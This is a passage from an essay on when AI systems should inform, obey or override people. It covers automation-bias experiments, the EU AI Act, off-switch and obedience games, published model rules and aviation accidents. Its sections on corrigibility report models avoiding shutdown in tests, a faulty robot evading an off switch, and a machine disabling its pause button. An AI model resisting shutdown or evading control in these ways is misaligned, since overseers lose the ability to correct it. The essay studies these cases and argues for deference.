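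The evidence on dependence is mixed. Studies have found that sycophancy makes people want to use a model again, but that is much weaker than being unable to manage without it. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites an experiment in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference, although people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, so this correlation doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

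### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, studied it with a simple task. Participants had to diagnose an invented disease by checking whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. In the third experiment, with 243 people, a simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about the ten with 60% dark cells. Participants then judged 25 more samples without it. The table gives their errors on samples with 60% dark cells:

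| Group | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |
| AI advice, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |

The task was easy, and people without help hardly ever made this mistake. Those with the AI made it about eight times as often, although more than 80% of them said they had detected errors by the AI. On average, they guessed that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true 17%, but knowing this rate evidently wasn't enough for them to tell when it was wrong.

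Warnings had uneven effects. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning reduced errors on these samples from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, the warned group's error rate (15%) did not differ significantly from that of the group that had never had advice (6%). Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning protected people from acquiring the bias, but the warned group's rate was still more than twice as high, so some of the bias may have remained.

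In the first experiment, 175 students worked with a similar AI. They made the error on 13% of the samples the AI misjudged if they had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Still, there is no downside to an assistant stating its error rate instead of its accuracy.

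European law relies on this kind of awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The companies must also enable those overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

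Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. Someone may over-rely on a system because of how their employer organises the work, but only the provider has a duty concerning awareness. It would also be hard to prove that an overseer had been biased in a particular decision, especially when nobody knows the right answer. The third experiment suggests a further weakness, since overseers might make nearly as many errors while the system was running even if the provider had warned them clearly.

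Automation bias is also the only psychological bias that the Act names. An overseer who stops a system because of a vivid but improbable danger makes the opposite mistake, which Article 14's awareness duty doesn't mention. These provisions also wouldn't help the insurance buyer much, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

How well people judge risks alone after getting advice seems to depend largely on the quality of that advice. Vicente and Matute's participants repeated the AI's mistake in their own decisions. In the disease study, participants working with the balanced system increasingly chose a cold, the most common of the three diseases, even in the answers they gave before seeing its advice. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, an AI corrected the false claims that had raised people's belief in a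 conspiracy theory, and belief fell to 3 to 6 points below its starting level.

All these effects appeared within a single session. A more serious worry is that people who consult an assistant about every danger for years will lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament similarly warned that people would miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. This is plausible, but testing it would require following people for months or years and regularly comparing their unaided judgements with those of people who had no assistant.

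### Comparing informing with overriding

If people always accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, informing them would never produce more errors than overriding them. Since they don't, the choice depends partly on how often each kind of mistake occurs. Suppose a decision has a right answer, such as whether a drain needs repair before winter. The user alone gets it wrong with probability u and the system with probability e. Let a be the share of mistaken users who accept correct advice, and b the share of correct users who accept mistaken advice. If their errors are independent, and a user who is wrong stays wrong when the system is wrong too, then:

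errors after informing = u(1 − e)(1 − a) + (1 − u)eb + ue

The first term covers users who reject a needed correction, the second covers users the system misleads, and the third covers cases where both are wrong. Overriding produces errors at rate e. The table shows the point at which overriding becomes more accurate for users who are wrong 30% of the time. The first row uses the acceptance rates for the balanced system in the disease study, and the other rows are hypothetical.

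| Mistaken users who accept correct advice | Correct users who accept mistaken advice | Overriding is more accurate if the system is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 42% | 25% of the time |
| 90% | 42% | 7% of the time |
| 90% | 10% | 5% of the time |

The rates in the first row probably understate how well informing users could work. They come from 46 people and a system that was wrong in half the cases, which gave users good reason to doubt it. An assistant with a strong record, clear explanations and an honest account of its uncertainty might come closer to the rates in the last row, which would make the case for overriding users much weaker. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores the user's right to decide, so it is most useful when other people bear the risk.

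Persuasion would lead people to accept more of the system's correct advice, but Costello and colleagues' results suggest that it could increase their acceptance of wrong advice by a similar amount. If people accepted all of the system's advice, they would make the same errors as if it had overridden them, but would think they had made the decision themselves.

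## When a machine should obey a person who may be wrong

Comparing error rates can show whether overriding people works better than informing them, but only if someone has measured how often the system is wrong. A machine that disagrees with an order usually has only its own estimate to go on, and that estimate may be the mistake. Computer scientists have studied this problem with small mathematical games between a person and a robot. The games leave out most of what real people are like, but they show which assumptions the case for obedience depends on.

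### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. The robot has three options. It can act without consulting the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0). The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person.

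Assume for now that the person knows U and always chooses correctly. Waiting then keeps every benefit of acting and removes every loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain over the robot's next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit it would lose by switching itself off and the expected harm it would do by acting unasked.

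In a hypothetical example, an action is worth +10 if it goes well and −100 if it ends in disaster. The robot estimates a 1% chance of disaster, so acting at once seems worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. Waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, because the supervisor blocks the action only when it would end in disaster.

The robot benefits from waiting because the person's decision gives it information about U, which a shutdown caused by lightning would not. A robot that is already certain of U has nothing to learn from the decision, so it should wait only for a person who never makes mistakes. Such overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want designers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. They also warn that a machine with too much uncertainty is not much use.

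Some people should not be able to switch a machine off. A toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car is one example, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it. For people between the toddler and a perfect supervisor, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that errors are random. The person allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and β is how erratic their choices are. Reward models use the same curve to relate scores to raters' choices. When β is small, the person errs only if little is at stake, and when it is very large, their choice is almost random. The robot has more reason to wait for the person's decision the less certain it is about U, and less reason the more erratic the person is.

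The game also assumes that the person knows the value of the action, which is just what someone who misjudges a danger does not know. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows whether the available code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely:

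| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Running version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Running version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person can get a worse result by making the final decision every time.

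Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the whole decision without loss. An AI can therefore leave the decision to a rational person if it can tell them everything it has observed. In the insurance example, the assistant has the claims records and the buyer knows about the damp cellar, which is a reason for the assistant to share what it knows before obeying. This works only as far as the buyer understands and believes what the assistant tells them. In some of these games, a little communication makes it optimal for the AI to defer less.

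### Working out what an order was for

In the off-switch game the robot proposes and the person approves. More often a person gives an order and the machine has to decide whether to carry it out. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from someone whose preferences it doesn't know. Each possible action has several features, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot sees the features and has to infer the weights from the orders. Two quantities describe how it behaves:

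- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered.
- Autonomy advantage is the average extra reward from the robot's action compared with the action the person ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so any robot with a positive autonomy advantage must sometimes disobey.

Their main theorem shows that a robot that considers all the orders it has received and picks the action with the highest expected reward never has a negative autonomy advantage. Carrying out the latest order is always an option, so the robot disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. A second theorem shows that this robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it will in general do strictly better than a robot that always obeys.

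If the robot's estimate of the weights converges on the true values, it ends up following orders only when they are right. This eventually helps most with people who make the most mistakes, though the robot learns from them more slowly because their orders are noisier evidence.

These results assume that the robot has the right list of features. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the list was wrong. Robots whose lists left out relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had obeyed blindly. Robots whose lists included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct list, but still did better than if they had obeyed blindly.

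The $84 insurance policy shows why. Suppose an assistant's model of its user contains only expected money, and the assistant assumes that people want more of it. No buyer who fits that model would order the policy, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake. If the model also has a feature for safety from a large loss, the order makes sense for a buyer who values that safety enough. Slovic's research on dread, control and fairness in effect lists features that a designer might otherwise leave out.

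Extra features have a drawback that the simulations don't capture. A model with enough of them can explain any order as reasonable, even a mistaken one. If a buyer wrongly believes the chance of loss is 1 in 119, an assistant might record that the buyer places a high value on security and never mention the error.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each order taken alone. If the model often can't, the robot continues to obey. Robots with missing features did better with this check, and robots with the right features did no worse in the long run.

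### Errors that point the same way

The simulated people in these studies err at random. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't, and the causes-of-death study showed how far errors in judging risk are from random. The main theorem still holds, because its proof covers any kind of error as long as the robot's model of the person is correct. But a robot that assumes random errors will learn the wrong thing from someone who consistently errs in one direction.

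Under the random-error formula, a person never blocks a good action more than half the time. Suppose a supervisor is so frightened of one vivid danger that they block 80% of the harmless actions that remind them of it. The robot must then conclude that these actions are bad for the supervisor, with U/β at ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. Further orders make it more confident of this, and some useful work goes undone. Now suppose the supervisor overlooks a less vivid danger and approves 80% of the harmful actions. The robot concludes that the supervisor wants them (U/β = +1.4) and may soon stop asking, so it does harm that nobody is checking for.

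Some methods of reward inference tolerate a wrong assumption about how noisy people are. Milli and colleagues prove this for a method that picks the weights under which the orders were most probable. A wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. But a bias about one kind of danger changes the ranking. To correct for this bias, the robot would have to know the direction of the error, which it can't learn from behaviour without further assumptions, as the insurance records and the doughnut shops showed.

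Other models of irrational people don't explain biased judgements of risk either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game for treating a non-rational person as somebody who minimises their own utility. People who dread plane crashes and ignore diabetes are neither choosing at random nor trying to hurt themselves.

### A biased supervisor can be worth obeying

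A supervisor with a strong bias may still stop harmful actions. In the earlier example, where an action yields +10 or −100, suppose the supervisor blocks half of the good actions and lets through 5% of the bad ones. If the machine estimates a 1% chance of disaster, acting alone seems worth 8.9 and deferring only 4.9 (0.99 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 100). But if the true chance is 10%, acting alone is worth −1 and deferring is worth 4.

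The table adds three other supervisors for comparison.

| Who decides | Good actions blocked | Bad actions blocked | Value if disaster has a 1% chance | Value if disaster has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always acts | 0% | 0% | 8.9 | −1 |
| Perfect supervisor | 0% | 100% | 9.9 | 9 |
| Fearful supervisor | 50% | 95% | 4.9 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 4.45 | −0.5 |
| Careless supervisor | 0% | 5% | 8.95 | −0.5 |

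The fearful supervisor blocks good actions as often as a coin toss would, but is far more useful than a coin toss when disasters are common, because they also block nearly all the bad actions. Deferring to them is better than acting alone when the chance of disaster is above 5%, because the expected harm they prevent is then greater than the expected benefit lost by blocking good actions.

This doesn't mean a machine should always defer to a fearful supervisor. Obeying loses 4 points if the 1% estimate is right and gains 5 if the 10% estimate is right, so it has the better expected value only if the machine gives the higher estimate at least a 44% chance of being right. The size of the disaster matters more. If a disaster meant losing 1,000 points instead of 100, deferring would be better even at 1%, with an expected value of 4.45 against −0.1 for acting alone.

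A machine that consults the supervisor and then re-estimates the risk itself can lose the benefit of consulting. If it starts from 1%, a block by the fearful supervisor raises its estimated chance of disaster only to 1.9%, because this supervisor blocks so many good actions. Acting still looks worth 7.9, so the machine would go ahead. It would do the same after every block, so it would act on its mistaken 1% estimate whether or not it consulted the supervisor.

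### Errors in the machine's own model

In these games, a robot obeys because it expects obedience to give a better result. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this expectation comes from the robot's model, and that people most need an off switch when the model is wrong.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54. A faulty robot then scores the risky action as 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. The fault and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The most anyone can gain in the game is 2, so the robot's expected value is negative whatever the person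 orders.

Adding an off switch makes no difference if the faulty robot decides for itself whether to respond. If the designers wire the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. The expected value rises to 0.9. But a robot that knows about the wiring may take a route where nobody can give the command, and then the problem returns.

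Carey also describes a case in which the trial period fails. Suppose the robot's model doesn't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad. While the robot obeys, it predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the check. Once it is free to choose, it takes the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down from then on.

Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module rather than requiring machines to obey every order. The module should be simple enough for engineers to verify and should work even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

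Other papers identify further gaps in the original argument. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine might not value learning about people's preferences, or might not be certain of learning the real ones. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this type will shut down when it should, but the proof assumes that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. That assumption fails for a supervisor with an exaggerated fear of the system.

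### Preserving people's power to reach their goals

If inferring what people want is so fragile, a machine could try to do without it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a machine that tries to preserve and increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have, without inferring what those goals are.

For each possible goal, the machine estimates the chance, C, that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham favour, the person's power in bits is:

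power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

A person who is sure of reaching any of four goals has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, the total would be log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. The machine then combines these figures across people and over time, giving extra weight to the people with the least power.

Such a machine wouldn't need to decide whether a fear was reasonable. A person might want to buy the $84 policy, so refusing would reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham expect the machine to ask for confirmation first, in case the order was a slip. In one of their examples, a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the machine asks them to confirm once and then obeys. Asking would catch a mistyped number, but a buyer who sincerely believed the loss had a 1-in-119 chance would confirm the order.

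In this model, the machine would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It would also disable the pause button if it expected people to press it too often or if they depended on it too heavily. A fearful supervisor would press the button often, so the machine might disable it.

The proposal still needs a model of how people with a given goal behave, and its worked examples assume random errors, as the earlier games did. Heitzig and Potham plan to test it empirically and call for independent attempts to find its flaws.

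### When the danger is the AI itself

The person and the machine may disagree about whether the machine is dangerous, as well as about a purchase or an action. People could easily be wrong about the danger, but it is hard to say whether they would overestimate or underestimate it.

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) review the psychological literature for biases that might distort people's views of AI risk. People may overestimate the danger after watching a film about killer robots or repeatedly seeing headlines about extinction, and underestimate it after repeatedly hearing companies describe their products as thoroughly tested. The availability heuristic could also lead people to overlook the worst outcomes, since nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity. And people may judge the whole field by whichever kind of failure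 has been in the news, or ignore how often similar projects have succeeded. These are predictions from research on other subjects, and Roy-Stang and Davies suggest experiments to test them. There are no statistics on deaths from advanced AI that could show whether the public's fear is too high or too low.

Even an AI system that has read everything people have written about AI risk is poorly placed to correct such errors when its own safety is in question, because a fault that makes it dangerous can also distort its estimate of the danger. Carey's faulty robot would sincerely report that the risky action was safe. Suppose 1 system in 100 has a fault like this, and that sound and faulty systems alike report that they are safe. The report is then no evidence either way, and the chance of a fault stays at 1%. If the fearful supervisor, who stops 95% of faulty systems and half of the sound ones,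 orders a system to stop, the chance that it is faulty rises to 1.9%. The order is weak evidence, but it is better evidence than the system's own report. A system that thinks it has been misjudged can offer better evidence, such as logs and test results that other people can check.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more optimistic about obedience. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that a request to shut down is a sign that something may be badly wrong, so a system that cares about the consequences should raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe and comply. He compares such a system to a dog that wants to eat something revolting but drops it when told to.

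How far this works depends on what the system assumes about its supervisor. If it has learned that people exaggerate unfamiliar and uncontrollable dangers, it may attribute the supervisor's block to dread and discount it, as when its estimate of the chance of disaster rises only from 1% to 1.9%. Thorstad's argument regains some force when the stakes are high. If the disaster is valued at −600 instead of −100, the block lowers the expected value of acting from 3.9 to −1.5, so even this heavily discounted warning would stop the machine.

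The experimental evidence on shutdown is mixed. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake in the task, so it is weak evidence of how a system would behave in an emergency. The models also date from 2025, and in 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions.

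A needless shutdown usually wastes some time and work, and people can restart the system once they have checked it. If a faulty system keeps running, they may not be able to reverse what it does. The possibility that a supervisor is biased is therefore a weak reason for a system to resist an order to stop what it is doing. An exception is when stopping immediately would be dangerous. A system steering a car at speed, for example, should bring the car to a safe halt before it shuts down.

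Obedience doesn't help if people underestimate the danger, because they never order the machine to stop. The careless supervisor in the table approves 95% of the bad actions, and when the chance of disaster is 10%, the machine would do better to propose nothing. A system with evidence that it is unsafe should report that evidence and refrain from acting, even if its supervisors would let it continue.

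## How designers can decide which judgements to follow

Designers have to decide in advance how a system will treat a frightened supervisor or an overconfident driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, arguing that the source of an AI agent's attitude to risk should depend on the agent's role. An agent that sends email and arranges meetings in its user's name is a representative. Other people will attribute its conduct to the user, so it should be as bold or as cautious as the user. An agent that manages investments is more like a tool. Its user mainly wants a good result, so the maker can choose the attitude to risk that tends to produce one.

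### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues take three possible rules from Thoma's work:

- Deferential: the agent adopts the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can.
- Required: the agent must have one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whoever the user is.
- Permissive: the agent may have any reasonable attitude, including its maker's.

An AI system that acts as a representative should follow the deferential rule, while one that acts as a tool can follow either of the other two rules. All three rules concern attitudes to risk, so even a deferential assistant can correct its user's factual errors.

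The choice of role also depends on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a very risky investment, and it leaves the client slightly richer than a safe one would have. If the client was cautious only to protect the money, they have lost nothing. But if they would still sack the adviser, they care about the risk taken as well as the result, and an AI agent working for them should defer to their judgement.

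Makers can also share control with users. They can let an agent copy its user's attitude to risk within limits, start everyone on the same setting and adjust it slightly, or make the agent more cautious with savings than with restaurant bookings. They can also offer a menu, as investment firms do. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's comparison of three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The least risky would have returned 8.1% a year with a worst loss of 14%, and the riskiest 10% a year with a worst loss of 44.4%. A customer can choose between them without knowing any decision theory. The broker also limits the choice by not offering a portfolio made up entirely of shares.

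A menu avoids the main practical difficulty with representatives, which is finding out the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a standard test of this attitude by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants choose ten times between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safe lottery four times and then switches to the risky one. Depending on the version of the test, between 56% and 81% of participants stayed with the safe lottery for longer.

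Most people are somewhat cautious, but an assistant needs to know how cautious its own user is. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that measurements of risk attitudes are inconsistent across individuals, methods and contexts, and that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. An assistant meant to copy its user may therefore copy the quirks of a test instead. If one questionnaire implied that the user would pay $20 for the insurance policy and another implied $60, an assistant offered it at $50 would buy or decline depending on which questionnaire its designer had picked.

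Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that makers publish track records instead. The maker of an AI travel agent with a cautious and a bold version could report how many flights each version's users missed and how long they waited at airports. They also suggest that an agent contact its user after a bad result, tell them that it had, say, a 20% chance of happening, and ask whether they still want decisions like that. This would be more informative than asking the user to rate the result, but people's attitudes to risk can change after a loss. For example, people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and then let it lapse. An agent that asked only after losses would miss how its user feels about risk at other times, so it should also ask after some of the gambles that paid off.

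### When nobody knows how cautious the user is

An agent often has to act before it has learned anything about its user. Buchak, whose theory allows for rational caution, proposes that anyone deciding for a stranger should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, the driver of a shared car finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk.

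Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the principle holds generally. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client protects the client from losses but also deprives them of gains, which they can reasonably complain about. Treating the loss as the more serious harm already assumes a strong aversion to risk. They conclude that a maker's choice of default will partly reflect the maker's own attitude to risk.

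They compare the choice to picking a medical test. One tuberculosis kit wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of sick ones, while another flags 10% of the healthy and misses 1% of the sick. The rarer the illness, the worse a missed case has to be, relative to a false alarm, for the second kit to be the better choice. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are infected, the second kit finds nine more cases and raises 81 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If only ten of the 1,000 are infected, a missed case has to be more than 99 times as bad. A designer who errs towards caution about every rare danger is likewise accepting many false alarms for each extra danger caught, usually without working out the ratio.

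Caution is also easy to confuse with doing nothing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, instructs a model to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-ranking principles conflict. This is often sensible for a chatbot, since a person who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but it would be a bad general rule for agents that look after people or property.

Suppose a home assistant receives a reading that has a 5% chance of indicating a carbon monoxide leak. Switching off the boiler and waking the family would give them a cold, annoying night, but doing nothing could kill them. The most cautious attitude plainly favours acting, because doing nothing is the riskier choice. Buchak's principle allows for this, since it concerns how bad the outcomes could be and doesn't distinguish between acting and waiting. A designer who implements it as "when in doubt,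 don't" is using a different principle.

Sometimes every option has the same worst outcome, as when a nervous flyer could die in a plane or in a car. In both Buchak's theory and the orthodox one, someone who compares the options only by chance of survival will never prefer the more dangerous one, however cautious they are. Flying is safer, so a cautious default would book the flight. If the user would rather drive, they probably have the odds wrong or care about something besides survival, and changing the agent's risk setting would address neither.

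A designer also has to specify what the agent should be cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose user is very anxious about being late. The car copies the user's caution about lateness and drives recklessly, because it works out that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit gives the best chance of arriving on time.

### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models. Neither company sticks to one of the three positions, and the rules differ depending on who is in danger.

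OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. A small number of its own rules bind everybody and rank highest, followed by the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, then those of users, and then a large set of defaults that users can change, sometimes just by implication. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible in this last group to "avoid being paternalistic". In the October 2025 version, it aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is "safe and feasible", and to give them the information they need to make their own decisions. If an adult wanted an overpriced insurance policy, the assistant would state the odds and then follow the order, which is close to the middle position.

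*Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the guidance on flattery in OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which said the assistant "may politely push back" when a request runs counter to the user's best interests. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's hope that its models would behave like "a firm sounding board". Pushing back in this way informs the user, but "may" makes it optional. Since people can take an assistant's silence as agreement, a stronger rule would require the assistant to mention any large difference between its estimate and the user's.

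OpenAI has revised the rules several times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a buyer's belief that a 1-in-1,000 chance is 1 in 119. An October 2025 update gives a clear case of correcting a belief while respecting the emotion attached to it. When users have delusions or are in distress, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

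OpenAI does want its models to override people in some cases. They should refuse to give instructions for self-harm, and with users aged 13 to 17 they should also refuse to take part in dangerous activities. Users cannot lift the prohibitions on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm to people. OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so the document is better evidence of how the company wants its models to behave than of how they actually behave.

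Anthropic calls its equivalent document for the Claude models a constitution. The January 2026 version relies less on ranked instructions and more on the model's judgement. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour their autonomy. It should also avoid flattery and white lies, express only as much confidence as the evidence supports, and volunteer information the user would probably want. Together, these rules mean that Claude should inform the user and then defer, much as OpenAI's models should.

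When a request could harm others, Anthropic wants Claude to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the people affected have consented. Claude may then refuse, which overrides the human's judgement. But Anthropic wants Claude to defer when the people legitimately overseeing it try to stop or correct it. Claude may object but should not resist, even if it is confident that they are wrong, for the same reason as in the formal work on obedience, which is that a fault in the model could also produce that confidence.

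Both sets of rules were developed around chatbots, which mostly override users by declining to help. The user can still act without the chatbot's help. An agent that holds the user's money or steers their car has much more power when it refuses, because the user may have no other way to carry out the decision at that moment. Engineers in aviation and road transport have dealt with such machines for decades.

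### Machines that already overrule people or yield to them

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were heading for each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had collision-avoidance systems, which exchange signals so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who was working two stations alone that night, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later their own system instructed them to climb, but they kept following the controller. The cargo crew followed their system's instruction to descend. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

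In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators listed the Russian crew's continued descent among the immediate causes. They also found that the rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system even if a controller says otherwise.

The situation was so dangerous because one crew followed the controller's instruction and the other followed the machine's. It would be too simple to conclude that the machine's judgement was better. The controller's order was reasonable, though a little late, and the controller didn't know what instructions the systems had given either crew. If the cargo plane had stayed level while the Russian jet descended, the two might well have missed each other. When several people's safety depends on acting together, designers have to decide in advance whose instruction takes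 priority, and everyone involved has to know.

Boeing gave priority to software in the 737 MAX, with even worse results. The software, called MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading activated it on planes that were climbing normally. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, the pilots could not keep it up, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

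Indonesian investigators criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and noted that the pilots' manuals hadn't described the system. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and can't push the nose down with more force than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the controls.

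An AI assistant that overrides someone based only on its own estimate is like the original MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. It needs a second source that could show the estimate to be wrong, such as a claims record or an engineer's inspection. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one flight in 100,000, two sensors that fail independently would both give a false alarm on only one flight in ten billion. Asking a language model the same question twice doesn't offer this protection, because both answers come from the same training.

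Handing the decision back to a person is a safeguard only if they have time to make it. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an employee was supervising it. According to the account that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, the car's software detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, then repeatedly reclassified it as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It alerted the supervisor 0.2 seconds before the impact.

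The official investigation found that the probable cause of the crash was that the supervisor was distracted by her phone, but also that an automatic braking system, which Uber had disabled, would likely have prevented it. Prosecutors charged only her. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn makers of AI agents against the same arrangement, in which a user must approve a plan at the last second and then takes the blame.

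Emergency braking is a difficulty for any rule that gives people more control as the danger grows. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose roughly such a rule in *AI and Human Oversight*, with people taking part in decisions where the risk is medium or high and only monitoring the system where it is low. They accept that human review can cause delays in emergencies. But the decision to brake in an emergency is high-risk, and the car can't consult anybody before making it, so people have to exercise their control beforehand, when they test the brakes and set the rule for using them.

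European law on speeding relies on informing drivers. All new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs or a digital map and alerts drivers when they exceed the limit. Some versions also ease off the accelerator. Drivers can override the system by pressing the pedal harder, or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

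Speeding endangers other people, so the argument about risks to others might have justified a hard limit. The law instead leaves the driver in charge, for good reasons. A camera can misread a sign, and a car that suddenly refused to exceed 30 on a motorway would itself be a danger. The police can also still fine the driver for speeding.

### Six questions for a designer

These precedents and the earlier arguments suggest a set of questions that a designer can ask about each kind of decision, in this order:

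1. Who bears the risk? If it is only the user, the system should inform them and then follow a considered choice. If other people bear it without having agreed to, the system may refuse.
2. Can the mistake be undone? The designer has to ask this about both mistakes, wrongly obeying and wrongly refusing, and lean towards the one that people can repair.
3. Has anybody tested the system's accuracy on this danger? If not, the system should give a range, admit that it has no track record, and leave the decision with a person unless waiting is clearly more dangerous.
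4. Has the person had useful feedback? A nurse who has seen a thousand patients with the same complaint may know more than the system does. A homeowner with twenty dry years behind them has learned very little about floods.
5. Does the judgement survive correct information? If the user understands the odds and repeats the order, the system should treat it as a preference.
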